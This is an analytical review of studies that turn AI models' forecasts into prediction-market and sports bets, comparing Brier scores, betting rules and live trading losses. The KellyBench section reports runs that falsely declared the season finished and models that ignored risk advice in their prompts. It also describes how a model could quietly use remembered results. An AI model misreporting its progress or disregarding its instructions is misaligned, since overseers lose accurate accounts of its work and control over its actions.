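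Returns also depend on which side of the market price a forecast falls. Using the same numbers as in the rate-cut case, Yang and colleagues add a second model that forecasts 45%. Its expected Brier score is better than that of the model that forecasts 90% (0.2625 against 0.33), but betting on its forecast means buying No, which loses 20 cents per dollar on average.

The paper's abstract mentions "promising market returns," although even GPT-5 lost nearly 6 cents per dollar. Gu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later wrote that every agent on the leaderboard lost money. Both statements can be true if "promising" means better than the market baseline, which lost 10 cents per dollar. Of the five models, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the baseline, and their intervals overlap with its interval.

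A forecaster that repeats the market price is a poor baseline because it gets the same ratio for Yes and No, so its return depends on how the program breaks ties. Ties go to Yes in the paper's main text and to No in an appendix.

All five models were better calibrated than the market but still had returns below 1, because good calibration isn't enough to identify mispriced contracts.

On contracts that ended in Yes, most models gave lower probabilities than the market, especially when the market was nearly certain. Looking only at these contracts exaggerates the difference if the market was better informed, but the low forecasts may still have been costly under this rule. If Yes costs $0.95 and a model gives it a 90% chance, the rule spends its whole dollar on No at $0.05. A model whose forecasts often lead to such bets is buying longshots, which lost 19% per dollar on Polymarket.

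The rule also requires a bet every time. Suppose Yes costs $0.62, No costs $0.40 and the model's forecast for Yes is 61%. Both ratios are below 1, so the forecast implies a loss on either side, but the bettor must still buy one. It is unclear how often this happened, because the main text gives Yes and No separate prices while an appendix assumes that they add up to $1.

The returns also combine early and late forecasts. Several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when an event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached. A bettor who used only the early forecasts might have earned higher returns.

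### Larger bets on larger disagreements

In July 2026, Gu and colleagues tested other betting rules on 94,453 forecasts of Kalshi and Polymarket events. The forecasts came from 18 forecasters, each of which covered at least 600 resolved events. Some of the forecasters were the same model with different prompts. The simulation used the bid and ask prices at the time of each forecast and assumed that no bet would move the price. Nicole Kagan, one of the five authors, works at Kalshi Research. Kalshi charges fees on trades, so it has an interest in evidence that betting can pay, but the researchers have released their betting data.

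Three of the rules are "proper" bets: the Brier rule, the log rule and the spherical rule. The Brier rule is the proportional betting described earlier. The spherical rule comes from a less common score, and its stakes usually fall between those of the other two.

The table shows four forecasters under the Brier rule. The score gap and the divergence are percentages of the money spent, so they add up to the return, apart from rounding. Gu and colleagues don't report the slope on disagreement, β, but it equals the return divided by twice the divergence.

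| Forecaster | Score gap | Divergence | Return (95% interval) | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% (27.4 to 50.9) | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% (16.7 to 42.7) | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% (14.4 to 41.4) | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% (2.3 to 33.3) | 0.26 |

For the first three models, outcomes supported most of the gap between their forecasts and the market prices. If Claude Fable 5 gives a probability of 70% and the contract costs 0.60, the best simple estimate is 0.60 + 0.87 × 0.10, or about 69%. Someone could use its probabilities with little adjustment, at least on questions like these.

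GPT-5.5 made money even though its probabilities were worse than the market's. As in the rate-cut case, only about a quarter of its disagreement with the market was justified, so the same 70% forecast should become about 63%. An auditor who saw only returns might rank GPT-5.5 a little behind GPT-5.6 Sol, but the quality of their probabilities is very different.

Comparing Claude Fable 5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro also shows why return is a poor way to rank forecasters. Claude's β was higher, but Gemini earned more because its forecasts differed more from the market odds.

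Five of the 18 forecasters had both a score gap and a return that were significantly positive. These were the first three in the table, plus Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with another prompt, and their β values ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Five more had positive returns despite negative score gaps, but of these only GPT-5.5 with prompt B clearly made a profit. The other eight lost money, though most of their losses could be due to chance, and their β values were between −0.09 and 0. GPT-5.5 returned +16.8%, +7.3% and −0.2% with three different prompts, so a model's betting result may not hold with a different prompt.

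These results are more favorable to models than those from ForecastBench, where no forecaster was significantly better than the market after correction for multiple comparisons. Gu and colleagues' 18 intervals have no such correction. But if the models were only as good as the market, fewer than one of the 18 would be expected to show a significant advantage by chance. The newer models probably have some information that prices lack.

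The advantage is still small by Brier score. It was 0.0076 per forecast for Gemini 3.1 Pro with prompt B, 0.0039 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.0033 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all below the 0.01 to 0.03 that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected of a skilled agent. Simulated bets on these models' forecasts returned 27% to 39%, although a leaderboard reader might treat such small gaps as a tie with the market.

### The same forecasts under other rules

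Gu and colleagues also tried several simpler rules. They report how much higher the Brier rule's return was than each simpler rule's, so subtracting that difference from the Brier rule's return gives the simpler rule's return.

| Betting rule | Gemini 3.1 Pro, B | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | +38.9% | +29.0% | +26.7% | +16.8% |
| Spherical | +33.2% | +22.1% | +23.5% | +12.9% |
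| Log | +28.4% | +21.5% | +23.3% | +11.7% |
| Fixed budget, divided by Kelly's formula | +14.6% | +12.2% | +11.0% | +8.2% |
| Same stake on every contract | +8.6% | +2.2% | +4.3% | +3.8% |
| Larger stakes on smaller disagreements | −0.3% | −4.6% | −1.8% | −1.8% |
| Only the largest disagreement in each event | +8.8% | −19.3% | −13.2% | −3.5% |
| Full Kelly, compounding | −100% | −100% | +1,247% | −100% |

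The same forecasts from Claude Fable 5 could gain 29% or lose 19% depending on the betting rule, even excluding full Kelly. The Brier rule did best because the models' large disagreements with the market contained useful information. Equal bets put as much money on tiny disagreements as on large ones, and the spread can exceed any advantage when the disagreement is tiny.

The paper's claim that proper betting is the only strategy that reliably turns accuracy into profit seems too strong. Equal stakes and the fixed-budget version of Kelly also had positive, though much smaller, returns for these four forecasters. For weaker forecasters, the choice of strategy hardly mattered. With GPT-5.4, whose β was about zero, the Brier rule returned −0.2% and equal stakes returned −2.5%.

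### Prices that may not have been available

A simulation is also least reliable when the model and the market disagree widely. In January 2026, Gemini 3 gave a 22% chance that Dallas would have more than two inches of rain that month, while Yes cost $0.98. The weather service had recorded 0.48 inches by January 23, and the model predicted that a storm would bring the total to between 1.0 and 1.5 inches. Its output also pointed out that the market gave more than three inches a higher probability than more than two, which is impossible because any total above three is also above two. The simulation bought No at $0.05 and made a 1,900% profit.

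The model was right, and the simulated bet cost less than 4 cents, but a price that wrong may have applied to only a few contracts. Assuming that a bettor could have bought any number of them would produce a very large simulated profit from one stale quote.

Another example shows how a wide spread can distort the comparison with the market. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3% chance that the quarterback Kirk Cousins would either stay with Atlanta or retire. Gu and colleagues describe a 75-point disagreement, because Yes cost $0.78. But No cost $0.83, so the highest bid for Yes was only $0.17 and the midpoint was below 50%. Under the paper's own rule for spreads, the disagreement was 14 points, yet Gu and colleagues sized the bet by the full 75. The bet made 21%. If the main simulation treated other contracts with wide spreads this way, it exaggerated both the models' disagreements with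 the market and the market's errors.

Fees would reduce the returns further. In the researchers' later live trial, fees were about 1 cent per contract, which is 2% of the cost of a 50-cent contract but 20% of a 5-cent one. The best forecasters' returns seem large enough to cover typical fees, if the bets could have been placed at the quoted prices.

The simulation also didn't correct prices for known biases, such as those in political markets, so some of the models' β might come from those biases rather than from knowledge of particular events.

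### Why full Kelly did so badly

Full Kelly betting lost nearly all of the bankroll for three of the four forecasters in the table and multiplied GPT-5.6 Sol's by more than 13. These figures depend heavily on which events are in the sample. For example, the bootstrap range for Claude Fable 5 included gains of more than a billion percent.

Gu and colleagues again blame Kelly's assumption that the forecast is true, which can lead to one ruinous bet. They are right, but the formula in their appendix would make the problem far worse. It sets the stake at |p − q|/(1 − q) of the bankroll for either side, with borrowing allowed if that is more than 100%. This is the correct Kelly stake for buying Yes, but the correct stake for No is (q − p)/q.

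In the Dallas example, with a price of 0.98 and a forecast of 22%, the appendix's formula gives a stake of 38 times the bankroll on No. The correct formula gives 78% of the bankroll, which is still reckless, but the bettor can't lose more than they have.

If the simulation used the formula as printed, its results are weak evidence about ordinary Kelly betting. The earlier approximation suggests that a bankroll bet at full Kelly should grow when β is above about ½, provided the disagreements aren't too large, and the best forecasters had a β well above that. The experiment didn't include fractional Kelly.

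### Types of forecaster

Two models with the same Brier score can have very different betting records. To study this, Gu and colleagues simulated four types of forecaster on 27,516 past contracts. They created each forecast by moving the market price up or down by a random amount, using the known outcome to control how often the move was in the right direction. All four types had the same advantage over the market's Brier score in one version of the test and the same disadvantage in the other.

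| Type | Share of disagreements up to 15 points | How often larger disagreements are right | Brier-rule return when better than the market | Brier-rule return when worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 85% | As often as small ones | +48.8% | −76.8% |
| Aggressive | 58% | As often as small ones | +37.7% | −38.8% |
| Dispersed | 68% | Somewhat less often | +44.3% | −30.4% |
| Brittle | 77% | Much less often | +45.4% | −60.2% |

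The Brier rule earned the most for every type when the forecaster was better than the market. When the forecaster was worse, the log rule lost the least, because its stakes rise more slowly as the forecaster's disagreement with the market grows. A bettor who isn't sure that a model beats the market therefore has reason to prefer the log rule.

However, the sizes of these returns are not realistic. The score difference was 0.05, several times the real advantages above. To beat the market by that much while disagreeing with it only slightly, the conservative forecaster had to choose the right side 99.9% of the time.

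Gu and colleagues then sorted 12 real models, mostly older than those in the main experiment. Seven, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were brittle and lost an average of 8.6%. Three were dispersed and lost 7.2%. The two conservative models, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, gained 14.2% and 17.5%, with standard errors of 8.8 and 7.2 points, so Gemini 3's profit could be luck. Each figure also comes from whichever proper rule suited the model best, so an auditor using one fixed rule would find somewhat worse returns.

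The brittle models were much better calibrated than the dispersed ones, with an average error of 0.024 compared with 0.082, and had better Brier scores, but they lost at least as much money. Their forecasts were usually close to the market price, which helps a Brier score, but the forecasts that differed more from it were often wrong.

Bets can make money despite a low win rate, since those furthest from the market price tend to be cheap. When brittle models disagreed with the price by at least 90 points, their bets won 16% of the time but returned 192%. When they disagreed by 70 to 90 points, their bets won 7% of the time and made a 57% loss.

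### Betting by confidence in PolyBench

In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) simulated each purchase against a saved Polymarket order book to account for liquidity loss. They collected the markets, along with news articles, between February 6 and 12, 2026, and obtained 36,165 predictions from seven models. All the markets they scored had closed by February 21.

This design gives the model more influence over the bets than the previous two. The model chooses which contracts to buy, can skip a market, and states its confidence in each choice. The program discards choices with confidence below 0.6 and spends $10 multiplied by the stated confidence on each of the others.

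The stake therefore depends on the model's stated probability of winning and not on the contract's price, even though the prompt tells models to look for mispriced contracts. A model that gives a 90-cent contract an 85% chance would bet $8.50, although that forecast implies an expected loss. A model that gives a 30-cent contract a 55% chance would bet nothing, although that forecast implies an expected gain of 83%.

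| Model | Correct choices | Average confidence | Return with equal stakes | Return weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 0.859 | +11.1% | +17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 0.855 | +4.1% | +6.2% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 0.871 | −12.4% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | 0.838 | −15.3% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 0.862 | −15.9% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 0.836 | −19.4% | −17.8% |
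| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | 0.808 | −26.1% | −25.2% |

If confidence means the probability of being right, every model was overconfident, by 10 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and by more than 40 for Trinity Large. Accuracy did not reliably predict profit. Trinity Large was wrong more than half the time but lost less than Grok 4.1 Fast, which was right 59% of the time.

The two profits are weak evidence of skill. Cheng and colleagues report each model's average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns, which was 0.02 for MiMo-V2-Flash and 0.01 for Gemini 3 Flash. Multiplying this ratio by the square root of the number of trades gives how many standard errors the average is from zero. Even if all of MiMo's roughly 5,100 predictions had led to trades, the result would be only 1.4, below the roughly 2 required for statistical significance. A few successful longshots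 that returned more than 1,000% each had a large effect. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are much clearer, with ratios between −0.17 and −0.22.

All seven models did better when their confidence determined the stakes. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were more confident when they were right. Another possible reason is that high confidence puts more money on favorites, where bets usually lose less per dollar than on longshots. Comparing bets at similar prices would separate the two explanations.

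Bets that the models labeled as based on recent news returned more than the overall average for six of the seven models, and five made a profit on them. MiMo's news bets returned 50%. This fits the idea that models add information mainly when they find something the price doesn't reflect yet, although the models chose the labels themselves and could give one bet several.

The two profitable models' returns held up while the maximum stake was $100 or less. Gemini's profit disappeared as the maximum approached $1,000, while MiMo's held up until about $500 and then also fell. A simulated profit on Polymarket may therefore be achievable with $50 bets but not with bets as large as a fund would place.

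### One set of forecasts, five trading rules

In *Beyond Forecasting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the trading rule matters for their own Polymarket agent. They reused the agent's saved forecasts and prices and changed only which forecasts became trades and how much money went into each trade.

| Trading rule | Trades | Return (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast is above the price | 58 | −10.7% (−24.7 to +3.2) |
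| Dollars in proportion to the disagreement | 58 | −55.5% (−71.8 to −29.2) |
| $10 if the disagreement exceeds 5 points | 48 | −9.3% (−25.1 to +6.8) |
| $10 after the agent's risk filters | 42 | −4.7% (−20.6 to +11.5) |
| Capped quarter Kelly after the same filters | 42 | +15.9% (+3.8 to +30.0) |

Betting in proportion to the disagreement was the best approach for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by far the worst here. A small part of the difference is that this agent divided dollars in that proportion, while Gu and colleagues' rule divides contracts. For the same disagreement, dividing dollars buys five times as many contracts at 10 cents as at 50 cents, so its returns depend more on longshots.

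The main reason is surely that the forecasts were poor. The archive's Brier score was 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time, and the agent's largest disagreements with the market tended to be wrong. In March 2026, for example, it gave an 82% chance that oil would not settle at $100 or more by the end of the month, while the market gave 35%. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of the bankroll on that forecast.

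The filters rejected trades with old market data, low confidence, little liquidity or too much money already on the same event. Together, the 16 rejected trades had lost 26%, so the filters removed some of the worst bets, but most of the change from loss to profit came from the stake sizes on the remaining 42 trades.

That is a small number of trades, and they were not independent, because the agent considered several thresholds for the price of oil and several for bitcoin. The bootstrap still resampled the trades as if they were independent. Some positions also hadn't settled, so their returns use the market price on the evaluation date. When the researchers added 90 trades from an earlier version and staked $10 on each, the combined return was 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%. The replay is good evidence that the rule can change the result, but weak evidence that this rule makes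 money.

### Accuracy against the World Cup odds

Some studies compare models with betting odds without placing bets. *WorldCupArena* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts from 13 systems 24 hours before each match of the 2026 World Cup and compared the systems with Polymarket, the bookmaker BetVictor and a group of football fans.

| Forecaster | Correct result | Exact score | Credit for close scores (0–100) |
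|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 with search | 70.7% | 17.2% | 68.5 |
| Football fans | 69.7% | 15.6% | 53.4 |
| BetVictor | 68.3% | 16.3% | 53.4 |
| Polymarket | 65.4% | 8.7% | – |

The best of the 13 systems predicted two or three more results correctly than BetVictor out of 104 matches. Its lead was much larger in predicting scores close to the actual ones, but exchanges don't usually pay for close scores. A bettor who gets 17.2% of exact scores right needs average odds of at least 5.8 to break even.

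The timing of the comparison favored the market because both sets of odds could be more recent than the forecasts. Nine of the systems received odds, when available, along with the other evidence, which helped them match the market. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive for reasons like these.

Counting correct picks doesn't show whether a system's forecasts justified a bet. All 13 systems expected Spain to beat Cape Verde, but the match ended 0–0. The market had given Spain an 89.1% chance of winning. At those odds, a system that gave Spain 80% should have bet against a Spanish win and would have won, while one that gave 95% should have backed Spain and would have lost. An accuracy table would mark both systems wrong. The project records full probabilities, so an auditor could apply a fixed betting rule to them.

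*WorldCup Arena* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), a separate study with almost the same name, found that six models predicted 63.9% of results correctly on average. Always picking the bookmaker's favorite would have been as accurate, and the models usually picked the favorite. They agreed with one another far more often than they were right, so taking a majority vote didn't improve accuracy.

Favorites happened to be good bets in this tournament. Ding and colleagues calculated that staking $100 on the favorite in every match would have made $1,041, a return of 10%, although the bookmaker's margin would normally produce a loss of about 5%. This strategy matched the return of the best of their four assistants using only the odds. A model that only copied the market's favorites would have looked like a successful bettor, so an auditor should always report the return from a simple strategy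 like this too.

### Why the simulations disagree

The four betting simulations differ in several ways at once.

| | Yang and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | *Beyond Forecasting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading costs | Possibly the spread | Spread, but no effect of order size | Spread and order size | Prices from the agent's trading records |
| Time of price | With the forecast, at least 3 hours before the end | With the forecast | With the forecast | With the forecast |
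| Stake | $1 on every contract | Several rules, including p − q | $10 times confidence | Five rules |
| Can skip a bet | No | Yes, if p is within the spread | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Losses for all models | Clear profits for six of 18 under the Brier rule | Profits for two of seven, possibly luck | From −55.5% to +15.9% |

Price timing can't explain much of the conflict, because all four studies use prices from about the time of the forecast. Trading costs probably aren't the main reason either. Cheng and colleagues accounted for costs in the most detail, but their $10 bets were small enough to get close to the best price, and five of their models still lost money.

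The staking rule explains much of the difference in the size of the returns. Gemini 3.1 Pro's return fell from 38.9% to 8.6% when Gu and colleagues put the same stake on every contract. Of their rules, this is the closest to Prophet Arena's. The return was still positive, so equal stakes alone don't explain the losses in 2025.

Better models seem to be the main reason for the change from losses to profits. Gu and colleagues later tested three of the Prophet Arena models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek R1, giving each the proper betting rule that suited it best. They still lost between 5% and 11%. A better rule couldn't make a profit from forecasts that didn't usefully disagree with the market odds, while the best models of 2026 could make a little money even with a crude rule.

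The remaining doubt is how much of the 27% to 39% a bettor could have collected. Under the Brier rule, most of the money is staked on the contracts where the model and the market disagree most, and those may have the fewest sellers at the quoted price. Running the 94,453 forecasts through saved order books, as Cheng and colleagues did with theirs, would settle this.

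## Models that place their own bets

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the highest simulated return, 38.9%, when Gu and colleagues bet on its forecasts by a fixed rule. When it managed its own bets through a season of English football, it lost 66% of its starting money on average. GPT-5.4 only broke even under the fixed rule but lost the least of the five models in the football test. A model that bets for itself also has to choose the bets, size them and place the orders correctly, so it can lose money even if its probabilities are good.

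### A replayed football season

The football test is KellyBench, which Grady and colleagues at the company General Reasoning published in April 2026. It replays the 2023–24 Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the model receives the fixtures and the closing odds, and can bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match will have more than 2.5 goals. After the bets settle, it gets the results and player statistics.

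The probabilities come from programs that the models write. The models have match records going back to 1993, player statistics from 2008 onwards and a computer without internet access. A run takes 500 to 1,000 commands and costs about $2,000 with GPT-5.4. The model must place at least one bet every matchday, but the bet can be as small as a penny, so the model can protect its money when it finds no good bets.

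The reward for each matchday is the change in the logarithm of the bankroll, which a model with correct probabilities would maximize by Kelly staking. Grady and colleagues ran each model five times and scaled the results to a starting bankroll of £100,000. The last column uses log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so a positive gap means the model's probabilities were worse than the market's on the bets it placed.

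| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets | Log-loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 | +0.080 |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. These returns are percentages of the starting bankroll, so they aren't comparable with returns on the money staked. A bettor with no information who staked 5% of the starting bankroll on each of 115 bets would expect to lose about 29% of that bankroll to the bookmaker's 5.3% margin. GPT-5.4's average loss is small by comparison, although one of its runs bet only pennies on 60% of matchdays.

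People did a little better. Someone with two years of football modeling experience spent a week on the task, tested about 260 variables, kept fewer than ten and gained 5.1% on 39 bets. An AI researcher with no betting experience lost 4.3%. Even if the football modeler's probabilities were right, those 39 bets would lose money 38% of the time, so the profit is only weak evidence that a careful bettor could have beaten these odds.

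### Worse probabilities than the bookmakers'

Grady and colleagues think the models lost mainly because their probabilities were worse than the market's. In support of this, the table shows that models with larger log-loss gaps also had larger losses. A full Kelly bettor with GPT-5.4's gap would typically lose 1.6% per bet even without the margin, and would have about 16% of the bankroll left after 115 bets. GPT-5.4 kept 92% of its bankroll on average because it staked much less than a full Kelly bettor would.

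The gap may make the models' forecasts look worse than they were, because it covers only the matches they chose to bet on. A model bets where its probability is furthest above the market's, which is also where it is most likely to have made a mistake. One GPT-5.4 run compared its program with the closing odds before betting and found a log loss of 0.974 for the program and 0.971 for the odds. The models also lacked some of the information in the closing odds, because they didn't see the team lineups until after the match.

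In the season's first match, newly promoted Burnley played Manchester City, the champions. A program written by Claude Opus 4.6 gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of winning, while the odds of 8.0 implied 12.5%. The Kelly stake for that probability and those odds is 31.5% of the bankroll. Opus bet a quarter of that stake, or £17 of the original £220. It also bet on a draw and on few goals, and lost all three bets. The stakes were correct for the probabilities, so the fault lay in the probabilities.

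Most runs had trouble with newly promoted teams because there was little or no recent Premier League data on them. In one run, GLM-5 worked out that its apparent advantage in betting on Luton Town was an error, since its data had no Premier League matches for the club. It then refused to bet on Luton but kept betting on Burnley and Sheffield United, which had been promoted alongside Luton. Grady and colleagues found that 22 of the 25 runs had no general method for handling promoted teams.

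Opus itself may not have thought Burnley had a 40% chance. In several runs, it recognized that its program was wrong about a promoted team but followed it anyway, because its instructions were to use a systematic method and avoid intuition. KellyBench therefore tests models' ability to build a forecasting program more directly than it tests their own beliefs. If Opus would have said 10% when asked about Burnley, the loss counts against the program and Opus's decision to follow it.

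### Plans the models didn't carry out

Nearly all the models discussed Kelly staking, but in nine of the 25 runs they used no systematic way of sizing their bets. In seven runs the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes and then never used it.

The clearest example is a run by Kimi K2.5, which wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly but later sent about 50 garbled commands in a row. Another malformed command then placed 98% of the bankroll, about £114,000, on Burnley against Luton. The run had been about 16% in profit until then. To stake that much deliberately under full Kelly at even odds, Kimi would have had to be 99% sure of winning.

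Other gaps between plan and action were less dramatic. GPT-5.4 wrote at length about Kelly staking but mostly bet a fixed 4% to 8% of its bankroll. A GLM-5 run wrote three reports that correctly blamed its losses on errors such as assuming a quarter of all matches would be draws, but it fixed none of these errors. In eight runs, the model declared the season finished before it had ended. One Kimi run did so 39 times as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40.

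Some models also placed bets that had a negative expected return by their own probabilities. A Gemini run lowered its threshold to accept bets with an expected return of −10%, and later went bankrupt. Accepting such bets is a betting error even if the model's probabilities are perfect.

Gemini's most profitable run gained 33.7% despite an error in its program. The program calculated each stake from a fixed bankroll of £200 instead of the current one, so the stakes didn't grow with the winnings. GPT-5.4's best run depended on one lucky bet. The model staked £8.64 on Aston Villa's match at Arsenal at odds of 10.0 and won £77.76, slightly more than the run's entire profit for the season.

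Runs that kept updating their methods lost 11.1% on average, compared with 70.0% for runs that never did. The more capable models were also more likely to update, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating. A better test was to give Opus the 52-point checklist that betting experts had written to grade the models' methods. Opus scored 26.5% without the checklist and 55.0% with it, and its average return improved from −11.2% to −0.7%. Only three runs used the checklist, so the improvement could be luck, but it suggests that Opus could use better methods than it chose unprompted.

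### Recalled results and a single season

The season ended before the training cutoffs of all five models, so they may have seen the results. One GPT-5.4 run recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, and noted that this favored bets on City and on a high score. But it followed its statistical program instead, as the instructions required. Grady and colleagues had warned the models that they would lose their bankroll if they didn't follow a systematic method.

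A model could use such knowledge less openly. The season averaged an unusually high 3.28 goals per match and had only 82 draws, compared with about 97 in a normal season. Programs that forecast football matches often include an adjustment that raises the probability of a draw, and a model that remembered the season could leave it out. Grady and colleagues saw no sign of this, and 22 of the 25 runs misjudged the chances of draws or longshots. Leaked results can't explain the losses, since they would have helped the models. But GPT-5.4's handling of the Burnley match is another reason not to assume its bets reflect its beliefs.

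Grady and colleagues acknowledge that the 5.3% margin makes it harder to profit. They chose it from the middle of bookmakers' 2% to 7% range and plan to use exchange odds in a later version. A smaller margin would help a model that is close to breaking even but wouldn't save one that loses its whole bankroll.

A more serious limitation is that all 25 runs bet on the same season of matches, so five runs of one model provide much less evidence than five seasons would. When Grady and colleagues randomly recombined Opus's daily results 50,000 times, about a third of the simulated seasons made a profit. Opus's average loss therefore doesn't rule out a small advantage, but Kimi's much larger loss clearly reflects serious failures.

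### Real money on two exchanges

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and a list of its positions, and could search the web, keep notes and trade. It could choose from 29 series of markets on subjects such as share indexes, temperatures and awards, but could put no more than 15% of its account into any one market.

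From February 9, the models also traded on Polymarket with real money, where they could search the whole exchange for markets.

| Model | Return on Kalshi | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.09% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.85% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.68% |
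| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.81% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | No trades |

The six models lost about $14,400 of their $60,000 on Kalshi. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance depended mainly on accurate predictions. Five of the models rank in the same order by return as by share of winning positions, but the sixth, GLM-4.7, lost the least money despite winning only 31% of its settled positions. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.66, which could easily be chance with only six models.

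The share of winning positions also doesn't account for the prices the models paid. Zhang and colleagues leave comparing the models' probabilities with market prices to future work, so their results can't show whether better probabilities led to better returns.

Selling early probably added to the losses. The models closed between 51% and 83% of their positions before the event was decided, and most of them lost money on these sales on average. If a contract's bid is 48 cents and its asking price is 50, buying it and immediately selling it loses 4% before fees. A model that keeps revising its forecast and trading on the changes pays this cost repeatedly, even if its final forecast is correct.

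The returns are also limited evidence of general forecasting ability, because between 71% and 97% of each model's settled Kalshi positions were on the weather. Many of these bets could win or lose together. On February 11, Grok 4.20 lost 9% of its account in about five hours when several related positions settled against it.

Grok 4.20's results also show that a short trial can mislead. Its account peaked on February 6, after 25 days, at a 15.5% gain following a long run of correct weather and market predictions. By March 9 it was down 20%.

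The Polymarket losses look much smaller, averaging 1.1% of the account. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks, but their other figures don't fit that comparison. The average Kalshi loss was already 13.8% on February 14 and reached 24.0% on March 9, so the accounts lost about 12% of their remaining value between those dates. The models also traded less on Polymarket. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades there, so most of its account may have stayed in cash, and a small loss on the account could still be a large loss on the money it bet.

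Zhang and colleagues tested four newer models with simulated money for three days. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on five trades and Gemini made no trades. The simulation filled every order, while the real exchanges often rejected orders because nobody was willing to trade at the requested price. The test was too short and too favorable to the models for its results to be weighed against the real losses.

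Wang and colleagues, who built the Polymarket agent with five trading rules, read the Kalshi losses as a reason to keep risk limits outside the model's control. They note that the models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, while the 15% limit held because the software enforced it. Such limits can prevent a disaster like Kimi's accidental bet, but they can't make bets profitable when the forecasts behind them are poor.

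### More accurate predictions, lower returns

Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small Qwen model to trade Bitcoin. Each day it received the price, trading volume and standard market indicators, and predicted whether the next day's market would rise, fall or stay roughly level. They first trained it on past examples, then trained it further with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

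The trained model predicted the market's direction significantly more accurately than the untrained one but earned a lower return in simulated trading. According to Wang and colleagues, the most accurate version lost 14.8%, even though a fixed rule turned its predictions into trades.

Jang and colleagues blame the reward, which was the same for every correct answer. Suppose Bitcoin rises 1% on nine days and falls 15% on one. A model that predicts a rise every day is right 90% of the time, but someone who follows it loses 7%. A second model correctly predicts five of the rises and the large fall, but wrongly predicts falls on the other four days. Someone who holds Bitcoin only when this model predicts a rise gains 5%, although the model is right just 60% of the time.

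The training therefore succeeded at a task that wasn't closely related to making money. The theorem that links a better score than the market's to profitable betting requires a proper scoring rule applied to probabilities. Jang and colleagues scored only whether the predicted direction was right, so their result doesn't conflict with the theorem. The "winner" in the paper's title had better accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show that its probabilities were better than the market's or that it had good probabilities and traded badly on them.

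The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that financial studies report forecast quality separately from the returns on the positions taken. It notes that there was also a gap between the two in M6, a forecasting and investment competition.

### Twenty-six days with $200

The most successful live test separated forecasting from betting. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro trade on Kalshi with $200 for 26 days in April and May 2026. Gemini searched the web and gave probabilities, and a program chose positions based on the difference between those probabilities and market prices. The program updated its positions every two hours as the forecasts and prices changed.

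Gemini made 1,605 forecasts, which led to 396 orders. Sellers filled 236 of them, across 129 markets. The account ended with $360.67, a gain of 80.33%, after $26.31 in fees. About half of the trades won, and the account never fell more than $31.47 below an earlier high.

The three best and three worst trades together contributed about $112 of the $161 profit, and without them the return falls to 24.2%. This lower figure may understate skill. A strategy that buys cheap contracts relies on a few large wins to offset many small losses, so removing equal numbers of wins and losses can remove far more profit than loss.

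In one case, Gemini found information that the market may have missed. The contract paid out if President Trump signed at least one executive order between April 19 and 25. Many news reports covered a recent order, and Yes cost 66 cents. Gemini lowered its probability from 77% to 31% after finding that Trump had signed that order on April 18, a day too early to count. The program bought No at 37 cents. Trump signed no orders that week, and the trades on this market earned $19.23.

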